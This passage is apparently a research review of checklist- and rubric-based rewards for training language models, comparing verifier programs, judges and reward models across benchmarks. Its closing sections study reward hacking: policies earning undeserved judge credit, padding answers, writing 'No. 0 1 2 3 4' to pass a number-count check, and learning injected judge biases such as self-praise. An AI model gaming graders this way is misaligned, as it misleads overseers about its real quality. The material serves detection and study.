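The model that writes the programs is given the instruction and one checklist item, but not the responses. It may write a Python function only for explicit syntax or format requirements, such as punctuation, particular characters, the number of paragraphs, simple grammar or a required keyword. The function takes the response as text, returns true or false, and uses only Python's standard library. Under its prompt, the model may not use approximations and must defer to a fictional human expert in most cases.

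The translation example suggests that the model doesn't always obey the ban on approximations, which works only if the model recognises when it is approximating. No short function can determine exactly whether a text is in Spanish, let alone whether a translation is accurate, yet a program passed the garbled response. It may have looked for characters such as "¿", much as the prompt's example looks for Arabic letters. Even that example is exact only about the script, not the language, since Persian and Urdu use the same Unicode ranges.

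RLCF's averaging limited the damage in this case. If the program checked only the first item, the garbled response would score 50 on that item and 0 on the other, and the correct translation would still score much higher.

### Training with and without programs

Viswanathan and colleagues trained two more policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one using only the verifier programs' results and one using only the judge's scores. The figures are again hard satisfaction rates on FollowBench.

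| | Average | Content | Format | Style | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 59.2 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 55.2 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 |
| Both | 75.3 | 66.4 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 |

Either kind of scoring alone improved the average by more than two points, and combining them improved it most. Adding verifier programs to the judge raised the average by 1.5 points.

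Adding verifier programs to the judge improved only the content score, with the policy satisfying 14 more content instructions. This is surprising because the programs check format, and few content constraints are about syntax. The format score fell from 68.7% to 64.0%, a loss of seven instructions. The policy also satisfied one fewer style instruction, and its situation score did not change. More surprisingly, training with either the judge alone or the programs alone left the policy worse on content than the starting model.

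The programs might have helped indirectly by changing which pairs pass RLCF's filter, which could affect any type of constraint. The programs-only policy must also have trained on different data, since a checklist with no programs gives no score in that run. This might explain how it followed five more style instructions and about four more situation instructions, even though programs can check neither type.

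Noise is a simpler explanation. Each row comes from one training run, and the 1.5-point benefit is hardly larger than a 1.2-point inconsistency in the published scores. The policy trained to imitate the 72B model's responses averages 69.9% in the breakdown by level and 71.1% in the breakdown by type, although both breakdowns should cover the same policy and instructions.

The ablation also leaves out IFEval, where programs should matter most because code checks every constraint. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, training directly on the programs' results beat their best judged checklists by 3.9 points, which gives an idea of how much accurate programs could help on IFEval. But they had a reliable program for every constraint, whereas RLCF has to infer the constraints from ordinary user requests and write new programs without testing them.

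### The untuned model

Verifier programs did more harm when the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned. Viswanathan and colleagues compared three ways of training this model: RLCF with programs, RLCF without programs, and ordinary supervised finetuning on WildChat.

| | Starting model | Finetuning | RLCF | RLCF without programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, hard, level 1 | 55.9 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
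| FollowBench, hard, level 5 | 19.5 | 40.3 | 28.3 | 36.3 |
| FollowBench, hard, average | 38.8 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| FollowBench, soft, average | 56.8 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| FollowBench, consecutive levels (CSL) | 1.20 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 24.1 | 8.8 | 21.6 | 27.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 9.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.9 |

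The policy trained without programs scored higher than the standard RLCF policy on every row. It led by 3.6 points on FollowBench's average hard satisfaction rate and by 8.0 points at level 5. On both Arena-Hard measures, the standard policy scored below the starting model, while the policy trained without programs scored above it. The only published score that is higher with programs is AlpacaEval without length correction, at 11.2% against 11.0%.

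The translation example may explain why. An untuned model sampled at a high temperature probably produces more broken or rambling text than an instruction-trained one. If such a response happens to contain the right keyword, it earns at least 50 points on that item whatever score the judge gives it, and it could become the chosen response. Viswanathan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

On the untuned model, supervised finetuning matched or beat checklist feedback at meeting every constraint, and its lead was largest on the longest instructions. RLCF improved the model by 14.7 points at level 1 but only 8.8 at level 5, where finetuning gained 20.8. This pattern by level is the reverse of the one for the instruction-trained model. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer requests may need to see examples of good answers before it can learn to meet five constraints at once from a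 ranking of its own attempts. However, finetuning also more than halved the Arena-Hard score.

### Safety

Checklist scores did much worse than Skywork on RewardBench's safety cases (71.4% against 93.0%), and Viswanathan and colleagues say RLCF isn't designed to replace safety training.

The RLCF study didn't measure whether the trained policies became more or less safe. The training set leaves out toxic conversations, so it probably contains few requests that a model should refuse. RLCF may therefore have had little effect on refusals, but rewarding a model for meeting every part of a request could also make it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

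### Sending each item to the right checker

Because RLCF averages the verifier program's score with the judge's, a response can still earn up to half the credit for an item that a correct program has failed. Several later systems instead try to identify which items should be scored by code alone.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its method, RLR³, scores each checklist item in one of two ways. If the item concerns a value such as a time, a list or a position in the image, a language model extracts that value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. If the item needs interpretation, a judge scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

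The extractor isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. Neither model is given the image, so neither can work out the answer and attribute it to the response. The method also forbids the checklist writer from turning a claim such as "the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle" into a true-or-false value and having the program check for "true", because the extractor would then make the whole judgment and the program would only confirm it.

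RLR³ also prevents minor items from making up for a serious failure. It classifies each item as essential or additional, and gives no reward to a response that fails one essential item or only partly satisfies two.

Yu and colleagues compared this with training that rewards only a correct final answer, using the same 30-billion-parameter model and three sets of training data. RLR³ raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4% to 77.7%, from 76.4% to 78.1%, and from 77.4% to 78.2%. The scores are somewhat optimistic for both methods because each comes from whichever of ten checkpoints did best on the benchmarks. They also reflect the complete design, including the extra checklist items, so they don't isolate the effect of the programs.

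A separate audit of the grader comes closer to showing what the verifier programs add. Removing them hardly changed the grader's accuracy on 1,000 ordinary responses, which went from 95.0% to 95.3%. But without them, the grader more often gave undeserved credit to responses that never stated a final answer (15.1% instead of 11.5%) and to responses written to deceive it (21.2% instead of 18.0%). This benefit, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed, could matter a good deal in training, where a policy may learn to produce whichever responses the grader overrates.

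Giving a judge access to code isn't enough to improve its judgments. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, which averaged 83.9% on three preference benchmarks as an ordinary judge. Adding a Python tool left the average almost unchanged, at 83.6%, and pasting checklists, grading criteria and other resources into the prompt lowered it to 81.0%. Skill-RM instead stores these resources in a folder with a written procedure for choosing among them, and the judge opens only what it needs for each case. This raised the average to 86.2%.

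The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Chen and colleagues compared Skill-RM with VerIF, an earlier reward that combines code checks with a language model's judgments, using the same training instructions and a similar form of online reinforcement learning. The policy trained with Skill-RM scored 84.8% on IFEval and the one trained with VerIF scored 83.7%, a difference of about six prompts. Both scored 27.6% on IFBench. Skill-RM's lead was larger on AdvancedIF, which includes longer conversations and system prompts, at 25.4% to 22.8%.

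### A judge that writes its own programs

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, train a judge to decide when to use code. Their system, ReVeR, has two 4-billion-parameter models. One writes a checklist from the instruction alone. The other reads a single response, writes and runs Python when a checklist item calls for it, and bases its verdict on the output. It can run up to three programs per response, so it can try to fix one that crashes.

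The chance to repair a program matters. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, produced the training examples with only one attempt allowed, 29.1% of its program calls crashed or timed out. RLCF has no such repair step. Crashes are also easier to detect than programs that check the wrong thing, since those can run without an error.

ReVeR's checklists separate hard rules, which score 0 or 1, from principles, which score from 0 to 100. The reward is

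S = (number of hard rules met) + (mean principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so a high score on principles can't make up for breaking a hard rule. Principles only affect the ranking of responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

One test case asks for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. Neither response names a college, but one contains 16 p's and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted the p's with a program and chose the response with 16 in all six runs. That response met three of four hard rules and scored 10 on the only principle, for a reward of 3 + 10/101, or 3.10, while the other received 2.00. Rubric-ARM's judge had the same letter-count rule but could not run code, and it chose the response with 13 in all six of its runs.

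Liu and Wang then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs labelled by each system. ReVeR raised the strict prompt-level score on IFEval from 72.1% to 77.1%, a gain of about 27 prompts, while Rubric-ARM raised it to 73.9%. On MulDimIF, another test of explicit constraints, ReVeR raised the score from 51.7% to 58.7%, and Rubric-ARM raised it to 54.4%. RLCF had gained only 0.1 points on the strict IFEval measure, though with different training instructions.

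The verifier programs probably explain some of ReVeR's advantage over Rubric-ARM, but ReVeR also has a newer base model, different training data and a different method for writing checklists. Training the judge clearly helped. On preference pairs built from IFEval prompts, an untrained Qwen3.5-4B with the same access to Python chose correctly 70.7% of the time, about the same as Rubric-ARM's 70.8%. After training, ReVeR reached 81.4%.

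Further training, however, made the checklist writer leave out some explicit requirements. Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to reward the writer whenever its checklist led the judge to score the preferred response higher, with no reward for ties. Two responses often meet the same hard rules, so the writer learned to rely more on principles, which rarely produce ties. On 123 instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. The lost items included requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

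Before this extra training, the judge picked the right response in 75.8% of the pairs that hard rules decided, but only 43.4% of those that principles decided, which is worse than guessing. The new checklists predicted preferences about as well overall, at 62.1% compared with 61.0% before. There were fewer ties, but principles now decided more of the pairs, and the small rise came from slightly better accuracy on both kinds of pair. The policy trained with the new checklists did slightly worse on the strict IFEval measure, at 76.7%, and lost 2.2 points on MulDimIF.

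## Do the gains hold in online reinforcement learning?

Policies trained online with checklist rewards usually beat the untrained policy, ordinary finetuning and policies trained on one overall score from a weak judge. It is still unclear whether they also beat policies trained online with a good reward model. In the most detailed comparison, the chat results are the opposite of those from DPO, and the measure of constraint following is badly distorted.

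### Scoring a group instead of a pair

RLCF used checklist scores only to rank fixed pairs, whereas GRPO uses the score itself as the reward. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the usual formula for response i, whose result is called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here Sᵢ is the response's checklist score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) writes each checklist once and reuses it for every response to the prompt.

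Only differences within the group matter. If all the responses pass an item, or all fail it, the item adds the same amount to every score and the subtraction removes it. Such an item doesn't help rank a pair either, but RLCF chose its pairs once and kept those with a large gap on some item. An online policy keeps learning to pass the items, so a checklist may stop distinguishing between its responses as training continues.

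Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens. They trained one Qwen3-8B model both to answer prompts and to write the checklists, alternating between the two roles every 50 steps. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with identical scores was 27% to 32% at each check up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

Their own method, RACE, updates the policy only on groups whose scores clearly differ. If the scores are close but the responses are varied, RACE treats this as a fault in the checklist and uses the group to retrain the checklist writer. Ties still made up 24.5% of the groups during training. In 95.5% of those ties, every response scored at least 0.8, so the checklists had mostly become too easy, at least by the judge's scores.

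Near ties cause a different problem, because plain GRPO amplifies noise in the judge's scores. Suppose four equally good responses receive 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 because the judge is slightly inconsistent. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41, which are as large as those in a group with real differences. RLCF's filter would probably have discarded pairs with such similar scores.

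RACE's ablations fit this account. The full method averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks. Updating the policy on every group lowered the average to 70.8%, and using a simpler filter for collapsed groups lowered it to 70.9%. Exact ties contribute almost nothing to the update, so most of the benefit of filtering probably comes from leaving out near ties.

Yes/no verdicts may also help. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CM2* that they vary less than open-ended scores, which leaves less noise for the normalisation to amplify. However, a wrong verdict changes the reward more than a small scoring error does. On a list of five equally weighted items, one wrong verdict moves the reward by 0.2.

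### Ways to combine the items

Suppose a user wants a packing list for a winter weekend in Oslo, with at most ten things, a reason for each and a cheerful tone. The policy writes four responses, and the judge checks each one against four items. (The example is invented.)

| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits a winter weekend in Oslo | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists at most ten things | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
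| Gives a reason for each | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Has a cheerful tone | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The weights for essential, important and optional items come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the formulas below, vⱼ is 1 if the response passes item j and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is the item's weight, K is the number of items and pⱼ is the share of the group that passes item j. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the advantage in brackets.

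| Rule | Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction met | Σvⱼ / K | 1.00 (+1.51) | 0.50 (−0.90) | 0.75 (+0.30) | 0.50 (−0.90) |
| Weighted sum | Σwⱼvⱼ / Σwⱼ | 1.00 (+1.53) | 0.67 (−0.12) | 0.67 (−0.12) | 0.43 (−1.28) |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every vⱼ = 1, else 0 | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Overall score after reading the list | f(prompt, response, list) | 0.9 (+1.43) | 0.5 (−0.65) | 0.7 (+0.39) | 0.4 (−1.17) |
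| Variance weights | Σpⱼ(1−pⱼ)vⱼ / Σpⱼ(1−pⱼ) | 1.00 (+1.53) | 0.36 (−0.72) | 0.64 (+0.24) | 0.27 (−1.04) |

Response A comes first under every rule, but the rules rank the others differently. Scoring by the fraction of items met ties B with D, although B keeps to the limit of ten things and D doesn't. The weighted sum ties B with C. All-or-nothing scoring gives B, C and D the same failing score. Under this rule, a badly written item that no response can pass makes the whole prompt useless.

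For the overall score, the judge reads the checklist and then rates the response as a whole. It can therefore penalize a serious failure heavily without anyone having to choose numerical weights, but it no longer gives a separate verdict on each item.

The last row illustrates the idea behind DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), which Cook and colleagues introduced in *Check Your Work*. DIVA gives more weight to items that distinguish between the responses in a group, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the reward. The row uses the simplest such rule, weighting each item by the variance of its yes/no verdicts, rather than DIVA's exact formula.

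Variance weighting gives the Oslo item a weight of zero because every response passes it. This makes no difference in GRPO, since removing the item from the first two rules would change the rewards but not the advantages. Variance weighting affects the advantages through the relative weights of the other items. The two items that half the responses pass get 0.25 each, and the cheerful tone item gets 0.19.

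A drawback of this rule is that variance doesn't measure importance. If only one response in sixteen passes an item, the item's weight is 0.06, even though that rare success might be what the policy needs to learn.

### Comparison with overall-score judging

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Stronger models wrote each question's checklist from a reference answer, and the checklists averaged 7.5 items. For a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, one essential item requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A judge can check for this recommendation without knowing how to work out the dose.

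The best policy was trained with the rule in which the judge reads the list and gives one score from 1 to 10. In relative terms, it scored up to 31% higher than a policy trained on the same kind of score without a list on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than lists written for each prompt, much as fixed qualities did in the RLCF experiments.

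Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no checklist | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| One score after reading a checklist | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The checklist added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as a checklist did, so part of the gain in the main experiment comes from the information in the checklists. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest checklist method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

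They also finetuned the policy on expert answers, but it reached only 20.4%. In the RLCF experiments, finetuning the same starting model did better on FollowBench than DPO with checklists. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but online training may suit an untuned model better because the policy can learn from its own improved responses instead of one early batch.

The importance labels didn't clearly help. Policies scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Checklists from the same writer, also based on reference answers, gave 35.9% in another comparison, so differences of a point or two may mean little. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

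GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so the policies may have learned its preferences. The GPQA result is a useful check because its questions have fixed answers. Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the training with judges of different sizes. Checklists improved the policy with every judge, and the largest gain was 4.7 points, with Qwen-7B-Instruct. This agrees with Dash and colleagues, whose checklist rewards beat a single verdict from a small judge but not from a larger one. Neither study included a reward model.

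### When is all-or-nothing better?

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the strictest reward rule. Its training method, RIFL, gives a reward of 1 if a response meets every checklist item and 0 otherwise. The paper used RIFL to train Llama 4 Maverick, which is much larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in most of these experiments.

RIFL also trains the models that write and apply the checklists. Finetuning the checklist writer on lists by human experts raised its F1 score against held-out expert lists from 0.639 to 0.790. The judge started as another copy of Maverick and was trained on human verdicts on individual items. Its F1 score for agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

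The AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 prompts and checklists, all written by people. Its three categories are complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. A response passes only if it meets every item on its checklist.

| | Complex requests | Carried over | System prompts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
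| Untrained policy | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The published mean for the mixed rule is 55.7, which repeats the first column. The three categories average 52.8.)

The all-or-nothing reward scored 4.5 points higher than the reward based on the fraction of checklist items met. In the fraction row, carried-over instructions appear easier than complex requests, the reverse of every other row. The two figures may have been swapped, which wouldn't change the mean. With the corrected mean, the mixed rule does slightly worse than the fraction alone, so scores don't rise steadily as the reward becomes stricter, although the published means imply that they do.

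He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward works because it pushes the policy to meet every item, which the benchmark's scoring also requires. They add that the fractional reward may be noisier because the judge can be wrong about individual items. The second explanation is less convincing, since the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts. If a judge is right about each item 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it recognises a complete success on a seven-item list only 48% of the time.

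How well the policy performs at the start probably matters more. Maverick already met every item on about half the prompts. If each response has a 50% chance of complete success, a group of eight will almost always contain both successes and failures. At 5%, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the strict rule gives no signal. A weaker policy, or one trained on longer checklists, may therefore need partial credit at first.

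Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. RIFL raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, from 37.4% to 40.3%, a gain of about eight of its 273 prompts. The IFEval score hardly moved, from 89.9% to 90.0%. He and colleagues compare RIFL only with the policy before training and with variants of RIFL, so these results don't show how well training with a reward model on the same prompts would have worked.

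### Conversations with tools

CM2 applies checklists to assistants that hold long conversations and call tools such as search engines. GPT-5 read existing conversations and wrote a checklist for each turn. In one example, the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target, and the assistant passes an item if it suggests cheaper options instead of going on to write a social media caption. An item can depend on an earlier one, in which case the assistant gets credit for it only after meeting the earlier one. Failing a compulsory item ends the conversation, because the user's next message is fixed in advance and might no longer make sense.

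The reward is the weighted share of items met in each turn, averaged over the turns. Zhang and colleagues compared using one advantage per conversation, one per turn, and one per step. The per-turn and per-step versions learned faster at first but then collapsed, while the per-conversation version kept improving. They blame judge noise, which enters the updates more often when each step has its own reward. They conclude that the items should be detailed but the reward should cover the whole conversation.

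The policy is an 8-billion-parameter model, first finetuned on 8,000 conversations and then trained on another 8,000. The table compares checklist training with further finetuning on the second set, and gives the judge model's scores.

| | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first finetuning | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| More finetuning | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
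| Checklist training | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| Judge model | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

Checklist training beat further finetuning by 8 to 14 points. The policy also scored higher than its judge on three of the four tests, which is possible because checking an item is easier than completing the task and because GPT-5 wrote the checklists. It scored lower than the judge on τ²-Bench, where conversations can be much longer than those in training. No run used a reward model or a single overall score as the reward, so the gain could come from online training in general rather than from checklists.

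*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has a similar gap. Its GRPO policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 71.7% on held-out checklists, compared with 41.8% after finetuning and 26.1% before any training. The policy had an advantage on this test because it was trained on the same kind of checklist reward.

### Against a current reward model

Cook and colleagues report in *Check Your Work* that DIVA improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8% and outperformed both holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* had earlier found that, under DPO, the older Skywork reward model performed much better than RLCF on AlpacaEval.

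In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-RM-V2, a newer reward model, as the reward in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B for 500 updates on prompts from a collection of about 271,000, with eight responses per prompt. For the checklist runs, a small Qwen3-1.7B judge used the checklist to give each response one overall score.

In EvoLM itself, the policy also learns to write the checklists. A checklist earns a higher reward the more it leads the judge to prefer one response over another. Many of these pairs compare a current response with one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the later one is better, so the method needs no human preferences. The checklists became more concrete as training went on. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the main item came to include the answer, 144. This makes judging easier, provided the policy has worked out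 the right answer.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | ZebraLogic | Mean of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 37.3 | 28.3 | 47.9 | 66.2 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 checklists | 34.4 | 45.5 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B checklists | 35.3 | 45.9 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 84.3 | 67.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 35.7 | 35.9 | 78.4 | 62.3 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| EvoLM | 37.7 | 42.2 | 86.2 | 68.5 | 82.3 | 69.3 |

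The Skywork policy has by far the lowest mean, and it scores 13.9 points below EvoLM on AlpacaEval. Plain prompted checklists also outperform it there by more than 17 points, so the result doesn't depend on EvoLM's training of the checklist writer.

However, more than half of the gap between the Skywork and EvoLM means comes from HumanEval+, a coding test, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rather than from tests of chat or instruction following. On MBPP+, another coding test, the two policies are only 2.3 points apart. A general loss of coding ability would presumably have lowered both coding scores, so training may have changed something else about the Skywork policy, such as how it presents answers, that hurts its scores on only some tests.

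Li and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to overoptimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit a fixed grader's errors. Skywork-RM-V2 is good at predicting preferences, scoring 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's checklists and small judge. But when they used an even smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell to 22.1%, close to what guessing would give on most of its questions. The policy trained with that judge still averaged 67.9%, well above the 59.7% for the policy trained with Skywork. A grader that weak can't have taught the policy much, so the gap may be mainly due to a problem with the Skywork run. A score for the untrained Qwen3-8B would help to settle this, but the main results don't include one.

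The IFEval scores are of little use for comparing constraint following. Chen and colleagues point out that the test checks the model's entire output, including the reasoning it writes before its answer. A forbidden comma in the reasoning therefore counts as a failure. When they re-ran EvoLM and checked only the final answers, it scored 77.6%, and RACE scored 78.2%. They didn't repeat this for Skywork.

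Chen and colleagues report a mean of 73.0% on eight tests for RACE and 63.5% for the reward model Skywork-RM-V2. They took the baseline results from earlier work, and Skywork's eight scores are identical to those in Li and colleagues' table, so this isn't a second comparison with the reward model. RACE's advantage over EvoLM, which averaged 71.3%, is fragile, since RACE averaged 71.4% with shorter training phases or a lower target for filtering out groups.

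These results neither confirm nor overturn the DPO finding. On chat, they suggest that the reward model's lead may disappear or reverse in online training, although EvoLM's evidence comes from a single Skywork run. They don't include a comparison on constraints, where RLCF had its advantage. Li and colleagues didn't test their policies on FollowBench, and their checklist runs use one overall score instead of a verdict on each item. A closer test of the original claim would be to train one policy with item-level checklist rewards and another with Skywork-RM-V2, on the same prompts, and compare how many final answers meet every constraint.

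## Can a model raise its checklist score without answering better?

Yes, and it can happen in three ways. The judge may mark an item as met when it isn't. Suppose an item asks for a drug's dose and the reason for choosing that drug. A judge might accept a response that gives only the dose. (The case is invented, but the mistake is a common one.)

The checklist may also leave out something important. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on medical checklists answers "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer fails both criteria that doctors wrote for the case, one of which is that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long reply.

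Finally, a response may satisfy a verifier program while barely answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model explained a topic well without constraints, but when the explanation had to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

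### When the judge gives undeserved credit

To find undeserved credit, researchers need a reference judge, meaning a stronger judge or panel that takes no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel and the training judge graded the same responses against the same checklists, so if only the training judge's reward rises, that judge must be the cause.

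Before training, they compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority vote on responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows each kind of mistake as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly "met" | Medical, wrongly "not met" | Science, wrongly "met" | Science, wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
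| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

(Mahmoud and colleagues call these false-positive and false-negative rates, but in every row the two mistakes and the agreement rate add up to 100%. The chance that a judge passes an item the response has failed is therefore higher than the table suggests.)

The weaker judges mostly err by giving too much credit. In online training, this is more dangerous than giving too little, which only slows learning, because a policy can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved credit.

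Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 updates, they looked at the items that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated an exploitation rate:

Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is an item's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the item and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. A rate of zero means that, for every newly credited item, at least one panel member accepted the credit.

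With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

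The rising rate of mistaken credits is weaker evidence than it seems. Once a policy stops making real progress, fewer of its new credits are genuine, so the share of mistaken ones grows even if their number doesn't. The HealthBench results are more convincing because that benchmark has its own criteria. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training, reaching 0.316. Each result comes from a single training run.

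Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. In 32.9% of them, the item had several parts and the response missed at least one. In 21.1%, the response only touched on the right topic. In 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, and in 16.6%, the response made the claim but left out a required reason or qualification. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

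The largest group suggests that checklist writers could improve their checklists simply by splitting compound items into separate questions, so that a judge could no longer pass a whole item because of one part. RLCF's preference for atomic items has the same aim.

### Knowing when to stop

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that needs no judge at all. They put the checklist into the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each instruction. They then calculated how probable the policy would find those same responses without the checklist:

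Δ = mean( ℓ without checklist − ℓ with checklist )

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what it would do with the checklist in view.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run can easily correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Δ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did, but the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop.

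### Learning what the judge likes

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge graded each response normally. A second judge checked only for a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout, and responses with that feature received a bonus of 0.5.

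Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, adding one bias to the reward at a time. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, while the reward excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. The other two runs, which rewarded blessings in an instruction-following dataset and a fixed layout in medical conversations, showed no reward hacking, perhaps because the policy produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus.

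On the instruction-following dataset, hacking began around step 116 when the favoured feature was particular words, step 301 when it was layout and step 478 when it was self-praise. Wang and colleagues explain these differences with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful response shows the favoured feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. It was 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for layout and 0.53 for self-praise. A policy that is learning the task will produce more of any feature that tends to accompany good answers, so it receives the bonus sooner. The pattern roughly holds across all six runs, though that is a small sample.

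The hacking also cost the policy real ability.

| | IFBench, strict | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without an added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
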